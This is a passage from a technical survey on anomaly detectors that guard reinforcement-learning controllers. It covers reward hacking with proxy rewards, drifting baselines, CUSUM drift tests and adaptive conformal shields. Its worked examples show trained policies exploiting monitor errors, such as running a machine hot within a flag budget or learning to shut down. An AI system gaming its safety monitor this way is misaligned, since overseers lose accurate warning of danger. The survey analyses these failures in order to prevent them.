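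Limiting how far the policy can move from familiar behaviour addresses the problem without correcting the detector. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a trusted policy and a proxy reward, the imperfect reward used in training. Here the proxy would be the task reward minus the learned penalty. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the trusted policy's states and actions. They define reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the trusted policy.

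Let P and T be the proxy and the true reward, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy. If their correlation is r, then

$$P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\, Z$$

where Z is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let w(s, a) be how many times as often the new policy π visits a state-action pair as the trusted policy does. Because Z averages zero under the trusted policy, its average under π is

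$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Z] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}\big[(w-1)Z\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]} = \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. Averaging the formula for P over π's visits and rearranging gives their main result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[T] \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

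If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy earns more true reward than the trusted one. Suppose r is 0.9 and the trusted policy runs the factory machine hot on 1% of steps. The term with χ² is about 0.04 for a new policy that runs hot on 2% of steps, and about 4.3 for one that always runs hot. In the second case, the proxy must rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula rules out a loss. If the new policy does something the trusted policy never did, the formula gives no guarantee.

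To apply this, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's, and penalise the current policy for those the trusted policy rarely visits. This resembles an anomaly penalty, but the network keeps training on the current policy's behaviour, so its errors are less likely to last than those of a fixed detector.

A simpler limit, common for language models, compares only the probabilities of actions. But in control tasks, small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment whose reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

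The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where values closer to zero are better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
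| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both limits prevented the disastrous results of training on the proxy alone, but only the limit on states and actions improved on the trusted policy in all three tasks. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task, where the best policy is presumably far from the trusted one. For these figures, each limit's weight was chosen using the true reward, which an engineer could not observe. The method also needs a trusted policy that is already acceptable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

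### From language models to machines

The argument about selection applies to any policy and any detector with systematic errors, and the traffic and glucose simulations confirm that it affects control tasks. The failure rates from language models are a poorer guide to these tasks, because a language model produces the text or activations that its detector reads, while a machine's controller can change a temperature reading only by changing the temperature or damaging the sensor. The controller therefore probably has fewer ways to lower its detector's score. The small excess costs that Li and colleagues measured with a fixed cost model also suggest that the effect is milder in control tasks.

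The number of attempts also matters, because more attempts give training more chances to find a rare error. Each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs generated about 100,000 answers. A physical robot can rarely practise that much, but a simulated one can practise far more. Training a controller in simulation may therefore select for exploiting such errors as strongly as training a language model does. The controller may also exploit errors in the simulator.

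Control tasks add a further difficulty because a controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, whereas each answer in the language-model tests by Wong and colleagues was a single decision, graded immediately. A series of small changes, each with a low score, can end in a state that the detector has no data on. Checking a trained controller therefore requires measuring the true cost over complete runs of the policy that will operate the machine.

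## How a drifting baseline makes the detector wrong

A detector can also lose accuracy even when the policy stays the same. Its baseline describes how the system ran at the time of recording, but real systems change as parts wear and operators take on different work. This change, called drift, can make the detector flag acceptable states or miss dangerous ones.

### What changes, and which errors rise

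Drift has many causes. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) mentions ageing industrial equipment and changes in the health of patients who wear monitoring devices. *OML-AD* (2024) sets out a standard distinction between virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, and real drift, in which the same inputs come to mean something different. For a detector that guards a controller, it helps to treat changes in the dynamics as a separate case, because an action can start to have a different effect while the states look the same.

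| Cause | Example | What changes | Errors that usually rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Warm weather heats the factory by 3 °C | Inputs | False alarms |
| Sensor miscalibration | The thermometer reads 3 °C too high | Inputs | False alarms |
| Changed demand | The machine handles heavier loads and runs warmer | Inputs | False alarms |
| Wear | A car's brakes weaken | Dynamics | Missed hazards |
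| New equipment | A garage fits stronger brakes | Dynamics | False alarms |
| Wear | An aged part tolerates less heat | Which states are dangerous | Missed hazards |

The size and direction of a change can alter these results. A thermometer that reads 7 °C too low causes both errors at once, because it makes about 94% of the machine's ordinary steps look too cool and shows a dangerous 70 °C as an unremarkable 63 °C.

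A shield can fail when the car's dynamics change. Suppose the brakes wear until they slow the car by 6 metres per second squared instead of 8. From 20 metres per second, the car now needs 33 metres to stop. A shield that still assumes 25 metres will brake too late, and the car will hit the wall at 10 metres per second despite full braking. With stronger brakes, the same shield would intervene earlier than necessary.

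Maintenance can cause drift too. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of a working water-treatment plant, describes sensors whose readings become noisy as dirt and moisture build up, then change again when operators clean the sensors. If a detector's baseline came mostly from dirty sensors, clean ones could look abnormal. The data also change dramatically as the plant alternates between producing water and pumping water backwards to wash its filters. A baseline recorded in only one of these modes would be wrong for the other.

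Müller and colleagues describe such changes with a hidden context that determines the system's states and dynamics at any moment. Some contexts are normal and others anomalous, but the available records usually cover only some of the normal ones. A detector fitted to these records cannot tell an unrecorded normal context from an anomalous one.

### When normal operation moves

Suppose warm weather raises the factory machine's mean temperature in the ordinary mode from 60 to 63 °C, with the same standard deviation of 2 °C. The detector still flags readings below 56.08 °C or above 63.92 °C. With Z as a standard normal variable, the new flag rate is

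$$P\Big(Z > \frac{63.92-63}{2}\Big) + P\Big(Z < \frac{56.08-63}{2}\Big) \approx 32\%$$

Before the drift, the detector flagged 5% of readings. After the drift, only about 0.02% of readings exceed 70 °C, which is about 800 times as many as before but still far fewer than the one in 100 that the owner was willing to accept. Only about one flag in 1,400 marks a dangerous reading.

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that a change of operating regime can cause persistent false alarms, and *CANDI* (2026) describes the resulting false positives as a significant problem in real systems. Averaging scores over time, the usual remedy, doesn't remove these persistent errors, because it reduces random variation and so makes the harmless shift stand out more clearly. If the machine's detector averaged 20 independent readings, with a threshold set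 for 5% false alarms at 60 °C, it would flag practically every average at 63 °C.

The effect of drift depends on how the controller uses the flags. If training continues with a fixed penalty λ per flag, drift can change which policy earns the most. Suppose the warm weather also raises the hot mode's mean by 3 °C, to 69 °C. The detector then flags 99% of the hot mode's steps, up from 85%, but the ordinary mode's flag rate rises much more. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 80 percentage points to 67, which raises the break-even penalty from 2.5 to about 2.98.

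With a penalty of 2.75, the agent would therefore do better in the ordinary mode before the drift and in the hot mode after it. That change is dangerous because the hot mode now exceeds 70 °C on 31% of steps. If switching off ends the episode, the agent now does better to switch off than to run in the ordinary mode at any penalty above 3.1, whereas before the drift this threshold was 20. The range of penalties that keep the machine in its ordinary mode has shrunk from 2.5–20 to about 2.98–3.10.

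Neither mode now meets the budget of 10% flagged steps. The ordinary mode exceeds it by about 22 percentage points, so with a step size of 1, λ rises by at least 0.22 per update, or at least 22 over 100 updates. As λ grows, the reward has less influence, and training favours anything that lowers the flag rate. If the controller can adjust the cooling, it must lower the average reading to about 61.3 °C to meet the budget. If a miscalibrated thermometer caused the drift, the machine's real average would be 58.3 °C, cooler than it needed to be. A controller that can't cool the machine further may learn to stop it, if stopping ends the episode.

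If the policy is frozen, its proposals stay the same, but the shield replaces more of them. If the shield intervenes at every flag, the average interval between interventions falls from 20 steps to about 3. If the fallback action is a shutdown, the plant can barely operate. Müller and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms. Operators might also switch the shield off and lose its protection against real overheating.

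### When the danger moves instead

Now suppose the machine's average temperature stays at 60 °C, but an ageing part lowers the safe limit from 70 to 63 °C. Readings between 63 and 63.92 °C are now dangerous, but the detector doesn't flag them. The table compares the two kinds of drift for a machine in the ordinary mode.

| Measure | Before drift | Mean rises to 63 °C | Danger limit falls to 63 °C |
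|---|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| Dangerous steps | about 3 in 10 million | 0.02% | 6.7% |
| Dangerous steps without a flag | none | none | 63% |

The flag rate is the same as before the part aged, so anyone who monitors only the alarms has no reason to suspect a problem. The detector is wrong because it still responds to each temperature as it did before, even though the same temperature now carries a different risk.

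Further training with a reward penalty does not help, because neither the task reward nor the flags have changed. Even a policy trained from scratch would learn the same behaviour. A policy with finer control over the temperature could do worse. If running warmer earned more reward, it might hold the machine at 63.5 °C, where every step is dangerous but none is flagged.

The constrained policy also appears to meet its constraint. It still runs hot on 6.25% of steps, and the detector flags exactly the 10% of steps that the budget allows, but about 12% of the policy's steps are now dangerous. The detector now misses some dangerous readings, so the flag budget no longer limits overheating. λ does not rise because the flag rate matches the budget.

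A shield that uses this detector intervenes on only 37% of the dangerous readings in the ordinary mode. Freezing the policy does not make this safer, because the policy keeps proposing actions that were acceptable under the old limit, and the shield accepts most of those that are now dangerous.

### Why conformal guarantees lapse

The conformal limit on false alarms assumes that a new normal run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration runs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this assumption fails when the new data come from a different distribution. If warm weather raises every new score, a new run will tend to rank near the top even though nothing is wrong.

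The possible damage has a limit. Let P be the distribution of normal data during calibration and Q the distribution after drift. Their total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. A false alarm is one such event, so if the target rate was α,

$$\text{false-alarm rate after drift} \;\le\; \alpha + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

For the machine's readings at 60 and 63 °C, the distance is about 0.55, so the formula allows a false-alarm rate of up to 60%, compared with the actual 32%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version of the formula, in which each calibration point adds to the possible error according to its own distance from the new data. When a system drifts steadily, old calibration points may be further away than recent ones and therefore add more.

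Engineers can rarely use this limit to certify a detector in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two densities. The distance also grows with the length of a run, because many small shifts together make old and new runs easier to tell apart. If readings are independent, setting the machine's threshold at about 6.9 °C either side of 60 °C gives a false alarm in 5% of normal 100-step runs. After the mean rises to 63 °C, about 91% of normal runs will contain one.

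When the part ages, the machine's temperatures still follow the calibration distribution, so the guarantee on flags remains valid, but the detector misses 63% of dangerous steps. Even a perfect test for changes in the readings would detect none. A threshold calibrated on dangerous examples, as in the filters of Mootz and colleagues, would also fail, because its examples would all come from above 70 °C and danger now starts at 63 °C.

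### Water treatment and computer networks

Much of the research on industrial anomaly detection uses data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The training data cover seven days of normal operation, and the test data cover four days that included 36 attacks. According to *DAICS* (2020), even normal behaviour differed between the two periods. One pump, for example, settled into a new normal state, and such shifts raise the false-alarm rate.

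A baseline can also be too narrow from the start. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single plant operates within a narrow regime, and that detectors trained at one facility generalise poorly to others. Plants differ in their equipment, set-points and daily cycles. A plant's own detector could lose accuracy in the same way when the owner replaces equipment or changes the settings.

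Drift can make a detector miss hazards. *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (2025) tested detectors on traffic from internet-connected devices and found that models trained only once failed to detect new anomalies after drift. A fixed model still did well on one less varied dataset, so age alone did not always make a model fail.

### Ageing disruption predictors

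Fusion research has some of the clearest measurements of how detectors get worse over several years. Aymerich (2022) trained a network to predict disruptions at the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, using 155 experimental runs from 2011–2013. The tests covered runs from that period and later.

| Period of test runs | False alarms among normal runs | Missed disruptions |
|---|---|---|
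| 2011–2013 | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 1 of 42 (2.4%) |
| 2016 | 3 of 41 (7.3%) | 3 of 29 (10.3%) |
| 2019–2020 | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 0 of 37 (0%) |

The false-alarm rate more than tripled between the first and last periods, but the counts are small and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the increase could be due to chance. The physical evidence for drift is more convincing. By 2019–2020, JET's normal runs used more heating power and had denser plasma that radiated more strongly. These conditions were rare among the normal training runs, and the false alarms tended to occur under them. The three missed disruptions in 2016 had another cause, since some runs that year disrupted very abruptly.

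Aymerich, Sias and colleagues (2023), in *CNN disruption predictor at JET*, call this predictor ageing and trace several of the false alarms to a missing view of the plasma. Harmless radiation had begun to appear near the outer edge, and the predictor's only camera, a horizontal one, could not distinguish it from dangerous radiation at the centre. When the team used a second camera and a new network design but kept the same old training runs, false alarms in the test fell from 14 to 1. The old data apparently contained enough information for a better predictor. However, the team redesigned the predictor after studying errors on the same test runs, so it may do less well on new ones.

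A new machine can drift faster because its operators deliberately push it into new conditions. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) describe this as an unanticipated problem at HL-3, a new Chinese tokamak, in *Implementing deep learning-based disruption prediction in a drifting data environment*. In *Augmenting the extrapolation capability of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes* (2025), they measured the effect by training a predictor on the lower part of the machine's range and testing it on the rest. In one test, plasma currents reached at most 520 kiloamperes in the training runs and up to 1,700 in the test runs.

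A standard predictor's accuracy fell quickly outside its training range, but the pattern depended on which quantity had changed. For plasma current and magnetic field, accuracy declined steadily with distance from the training data. For stored energy and pressure, it stayed fairly stable up to a point and then dropped sharply, perhaps because the plasma had switched to a different way of holding its energy. A detector that has stayed accurate despite some drift may therefore fail suddenly after a little more drift.

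### Sepsis alerts

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a model that predicts sepsis four hours after a patient enters intensive care. The researchers trained it on patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019, with an alarm threshold of 10% risk. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 developed sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the original period. The miss rate among patients with sepsis and the false alarm rate among those without it therefore each rose by 8 to 9 percentage points.

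*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* notes that a widely used hospital sepsis algorithm produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care. It lists changes in patients' characteristics and in how common the predicted outcome is as two main causes of drift. A change in how common the outcome is can change how often alarms are correct, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous cases and flags 5% of safe ones. If the share of dangerous cases rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the share of flags that are correct rises from 1.9% to 16%, but the detector also misses ten times as many dangerous cases.

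The JET, HL-3 and sepsis models all learned from examples of both failure and normal operation. Detectors trained only on normal data may be more vulnerable to harmless drift, because they flag any departure from the baseline. These studies did not compare the two approaches, so the difference is uncertain.

### Studies that combine a detector, a policy and drift

In the measured cases above, people or separate safety systems act on the alarms. Very few studies test a detector together with a learned policy while the system slowly changes. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most safe reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment and constraints known in advance.

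In the LunarLander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, a frozen policy lands a spacecraft while each movement gradually becomes larger than it should be, over 200 steps. The best of eight detectors had an AUC of 0.87, but it took an average of 326 steps to raise its first flag, out of the 334 that remained after the drift began. A faster detector took 81 steps but had an AUC of 0.80. If the best detector had been set to catch 95% of the affected steps, its false-alarm rate would have been 49%.

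The scores in these tests didn't influence the policy, so the results don't show what a penalty or shield based on them would have done. The drift was slow relative to one landing, but wear that takes months would change each run much less and could be harder to notice from any single run. Drift can also harm the policy at the same time as the detector, as when a 10% increase in acceleration made Gardille and Ahmad's braking policy hit the obstacle. GUARD's failed transfer to a real robot hand involved a similar mismatch, but between simulation and hardware rather than over time.

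In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study policies that keep learning as conditions change, and say only a few recent studies address this problem. In two of their tests, a simulated robot repeatedly loses and regains limbs and must stay below a speed limit. In a third, a robot arm has to do different tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally could not stay safe while also remembering how to handle earlier conditions. But the changes were abrupt, the agent knew when they happened, and the simulator supplied the true cost. The tests therefore don't cover the errors that a learned cost with an outdated baseline would add.

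In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) addresses outdated limits more directly. In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, constraints that adapted to detected and predicted conditions led to fewer safety violations than fixed constraints. This advantage depends on estimating the conditions correctly, and the system must still have a safe action available when the constraints tighten.

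## Detecting drift and updating the detector

Keeping a detector up to date means noticing that conditions have changed and then deciding what should count as normal. A statistical test can detect many changes from the detector's scores alone. Deciding what should count as normal is harder because the scores do not show whether a change is harmless.

### Testing for drift with CUSUM

A single flag is weak evidence of drift, since the factory machine's detector flags 5% of normal readings anyway. Drift tests therefore combine many readings. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the baseline mean. The test keeps a running total

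$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at each step stops ordinary variation from building up, and the floor at zero stops a long cool spell from hiding a later rise. A second total with the sign of z reversed detects cooling.

Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5, and warm weather raises the machine's mean from 60 to 63 °C just before the third reading.

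| Reading (°C) | 60.4 | 58.8 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

The alarm comes at the fifth warm reading. The detector itself flags only two of those five.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) name the two main measures of such a test, the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. If readings are independent, the settings above give a false alarm about once in 930 readings and detect a 3 °C rise after about six readings and a 0.5 °C rise after about 140. With one reading every five minutes, a false alarm would occur about every three days. Raising h to 10 would extend this to more than a year and increase the delay for a 3 °C rise to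 only about 11 readings. Real readings usually resemble their neighbours, which makes false alarms more frequent, so engineers should choose h using records of normal operation.

For a system with many sensors, the same test can use the anomaly score instead of the temperature. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) applies classical quality-control statistics of this kind to very large datasets. With limited computing time, its method detected drift more reliably than earlier ones.

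### Why a drift alarm does not measure danger

CUSUM would raise the same alarm whether the weather was warm, the thermometer read too high or the cooling system was starting to fail. It would raise no extra alarms if an ageing part lowered the safe limit to 63 °C, because the readings would not change. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) makes the same point about drift tests without labels in general, which assume that the inputs and their meaning tend to change together.

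Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method works as follows:

1. Use labelled data from the original conditions to calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate.
2. As new labels arrive, update a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

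The confidence limits stay valid however often an engineer checks them, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if the data keep drifting. The labels can arrive late and cover only some of the predictions. However, a long period with few errors can delay the alarm. If the error rate is 1% for 9,000 checks and then 10% for 1,000, the average is still only 1.9%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

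In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the new labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors, and they monitor how often the predicted error is high. In one set of experiments, they left certain groups out of the first model's training data and then gradually reintroduced them. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, but it caught 40% to 90% of the large ones, and usually fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

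The control of false alarms assumes that wrongly marked cases do not become more common after the drift. The second model must also be trained on labelled errors, which an engineer with only normal-operation data does not have. Because this model uses only the inputs, its predictions would be the same before and after the machine's part aged.

### Retraining on recent data

Refitting the baseline to recent records after a drift alarm works well in warm weather. With a new mean of 63 °C, the flag rate returns to 5%, and the detector still flags every reading above 70 °C because its upper threshold is 66.9 °C.

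Now suppose the cooling system is slowly failing. The mean temperature rises by 0.001 °C per step, and after each reading x the detector updates its baseline mean μ by

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.01\,(x - \mu)$$

The baseline then lags only about 0.1 °C behind the real mean, and the flag rate stays close to 5%. After 8,000 steps the machine averages 68 °C, and 16% of steps exceed 70 °C. The detector's upper threshold has risen to 71.8 °C, so it misses about five-sixths of these dangerous steps. The original detector would have flagged 98% of all steps.

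Leaving flagged records out of the retraining data does not prevent this, because most readings go unflagged at every stage of a slow rise. Excluding them also makes the baseline too narrow. If the machine still ran normally at 60 °C and the engineer re-estimated the mean and standard deviation from unflagged readings only, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 9% after one update and approach 18% after many.

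The policy can also shift the baseline by itself. In the earlier constrained training example, the policy was allowed to trigger flags on up to 10% of steps, and it ran hot on 6.25% of them. Suppose the engineer refits the detector to that policy's records, retrains the policy under the same budget, and repeats both steps.

| Times retrained | Steps in hot mode | Steps flagged | Steps above 70 °C |
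|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 10% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 43% | 10% | 0.98% |
| 4 | 100% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Each round adds more hot steps to the baseline, so the detector accepts a wider range and the next policy can run the machine hot more often. After four rounds, the machine itself has not changed, but it always runs hot while staying within its flag budget.

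Retraining only on recent data also discards information that may become useful again. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that old conditions often return, for example with the seasons. A detector refitted in summer would flag about 32% of normal readings in winter, so it makes sense to keep the old baselines. Policies have the same problem. Coursey and colleagues tried penalising changes to the parts of a network that were important under earlier conditions, but this only partly resolved the conflict between staying safe and retaining what the network had learned.

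### Fixed limits, reviews and labelled checks

A fixed outer limit can stop a moving baseline from hiding a known danger. If the machine's detector flags every reading above 70 °C regardless of the baseline, it will detect the failing cooling system. In the repeated retraining above, however, the detector already flags these readings, but the budget allows too many of them. The outer limit therefore needs its own budget. Allowing 1 step in 100 above 70 °C would limit the hot mode to about 43% of steps.

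Engineers can also limit how far the baseline may move without approval. If the baseline's mean can't rise above 64 °C, the upper threshold stays below 68 °C. But fixed limits work only when someone knows the dangerous value and that value stays the same, so they would not help with the ageing part.

A reviewer should compare a new baseline with the original as well as the previous one, since a slow failure makes each change look small. The reviewer also needs information from outside the detector's data. The room temperature can confirm that warm weather caused the rise, and a second thermometer can reveal a faulty sensor. It also helps to run the new detector on stored examples of danger. A stored reading of 70.5 °C would raise no flag under the 68 °C baseline, which is a good reason to reject the update.

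When the danger itself changes, someone has to inspect the real system. After the safe limit falls to 63 °C, 6.7% of steps are dangerous, so inspecting 44 random steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Showing that a system is safe takes more inspections. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 steps are dangerous, an inspector must check 299 random steps and find no danger. The inspections must include unflagged steps. An inspector who checked only flagged steps would find that half were dangerous, which is a clear warning, but these make up only 2.5% of all steps, well below the true rate of 6.7%.

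The system may have to keep running during a review. Tomashevskiy distinguishes constraints that are out of date from constraints that change too late. His method divides the predicted speed of change by the speed at which the controller has recently adapted, and tightens the constraints when the ratio exceeds 1. In the experiment, the method read current traffic conditions from the simulator, so the results don't show how well it would detect changes from sensor data.

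### Adaptive conformal inference

Standard conformal calibration chooses a threshold once, from held-out data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep adjusting the calibration as new data arrive. At each step, their method predicts a range for the next value and then observes the true one. Let err_t be 1 if the true value falls outside the range and 0 otherwise. For a target error rate α, the method updates the level α_t that it uses to set the range:

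$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

A lower α_t gives a wider range. With a target error rate of 5% and a step size γ of 0.005, an error lowers α_t by 0.00475 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.00025, so one error offsets 19 correct predictions.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}$$

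If α_t falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next prediction can't be an error and α_t rises again. The opposite happens above 1. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

$$\Big|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha\Big| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the settings above and a starting level of 5%, the average error rate is within 19 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1.9 points after 10,000.

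This holds for any sequence of data, including one that the policy itself changes. But it limits only the average error rate over time, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee than the standard one. For example, ninety-five days without errors and then five days of only errors would also average 5%. A larger γ makes the range adapt faster to drift but also fluctuate more.

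Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. It performed well on all 12 stocks. Gibbs and Candès present four where a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

### A constant flag rate is not a constant risk

The update requires feedback on whether each prediction was right. A stock's volatility is public by the next day, but an anomaly detector receives no such feedback. To control its false-alarm rate, someone would have to judge whether each flagged step was really normal. Without these judgements, an engineer might count every flag as an error, and the method would then hold the flag rate at 5% regardless of whether the flagged steps were anomalous.

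Suppose the machine's detector adjusts its threshold in this way, and its score is the distance from 60 °C.

| Situation | Steps flagged | Dangerous steps | Dangerous steps without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 5% | about 3 in 10 million | none |
| Mean rises to 68 °C | 5% | 16% | 68% |
| Safe limit falls to 63 °C | 5% | 6.7% | 63% |

When the machine warms up, the upper threshold rises to 71.3 °C to keep the flag rate at its target. The threshold does not change when the part ages, because the flag rate is already on target.

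An engineer could count missed hazards as errors instead. This would control something closer to the real risk, but someone would have to check unflagged steps for danger. The method would also relax the detector after every step without a miss, until misses occurred at the target rate or the detector stopped flagging anything.

### A shield that adapts to changed dynamics

Adaptive conformal inference suits predictions of the next state much better, because the system observes the true next state one step later. Kwon and colleagues use this in a shield that adapts to changes in gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping. None of these is directly visible to the shield, so it infers their effect from recent transitions. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of k fixed networks:

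$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

The networks g_i are trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes. During operation, the shield recalculates only the weights b_i to best fit recent transitions, which is fast and requires no retraining. The policy also receives these weights as input.

A given function ν measures how safe a state is, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle. If ν is comfortably high, the policy acts freely. Otherwise the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state ŝ for each, and calculates

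$$\nu(\hat s) - 2L\,\Gamma_t$$

where Γ_t is the current conformal limit on the prediction error and L limits how fast ν can change with the state. The shield picks at random from the best actions with a positive score. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

Kwon and colleagues tested this with two simulated robots on four tasks each. In training, they drew each physical parameter from the range 0.3 to 1.7, presumably as a multiple of its normal value. In the tests, they used 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. They compared the method with six others, including CPO and Sauté, and gave the others the true parameter values. The full method, which also discourages risky actions during training, consistently earned high reward with few violations. CPO and Sauté also had few violations but often earned less reward. Each method had only three training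 runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

The shield intervened on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. It intervened whenever the robot was too close to danger to skip the full check, so the policy's proposed action may often have been safe.

Their theorem assumes that the prediction error stays within Γ_t with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

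$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for situations in which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 2%, as in the experiments, the limit is 2% if a safe action is always available, but 11.8% if ε̄ is 0.1. The proof also requires that the safety features change by only a limited amount per step. Conformal adaptation supports the assumption about prediction errors only on average over time.

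This shield addresses changed dynamics, but not changes in which states are dangerous. The designer supplies ν, whereas a detector would have to learn it from normal data. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so for a fast car ν would have to include the stopping distance, which grows as the brakes wear. In the tests, the parameters changed between episodes, not gradually during one long deployment, so the results don't show how the shield performs under slow wear. Nath and colleagues instead calibrate their predictions once and keep the planner within states that the calibration data cover, which would not protect against new dynamics in those states.

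### What theory proves about changing constraints

Theorists study a simpler problem in which a learner chooses a policy for each episode and then observes rewards and true costs. Regret is the total reward it loses compared with a benchmark policy, and violation is the total cost it incurs above the budget. With a good algorithm, both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero.

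If rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and constraint violation grow sublinearly when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to work from 2009, and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still starts from it.

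*Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) gives an example in which a single change in reward can cause a loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Suppose wear limits the factory machine to 500 hot runs in 1,000 episodes. A hot run earns 1 in the first half and either 1.2 or 0.8 in the second. If the controller has made at least 250 hot runs by halfway, it loses at least 50 when the reward rises, because it has too few runs left. If it has made fewer, it loses at least 50 when the reward falls.

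Positive results therefore limit the amount of change or use an easier benchmark. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, add up all changes from one episode to the next in the rewards, constraints, dynamics and best policy. If this total is B over M episodes, both regret and violation grow roughly as

$$M^{2/3} B^{1/3}$$

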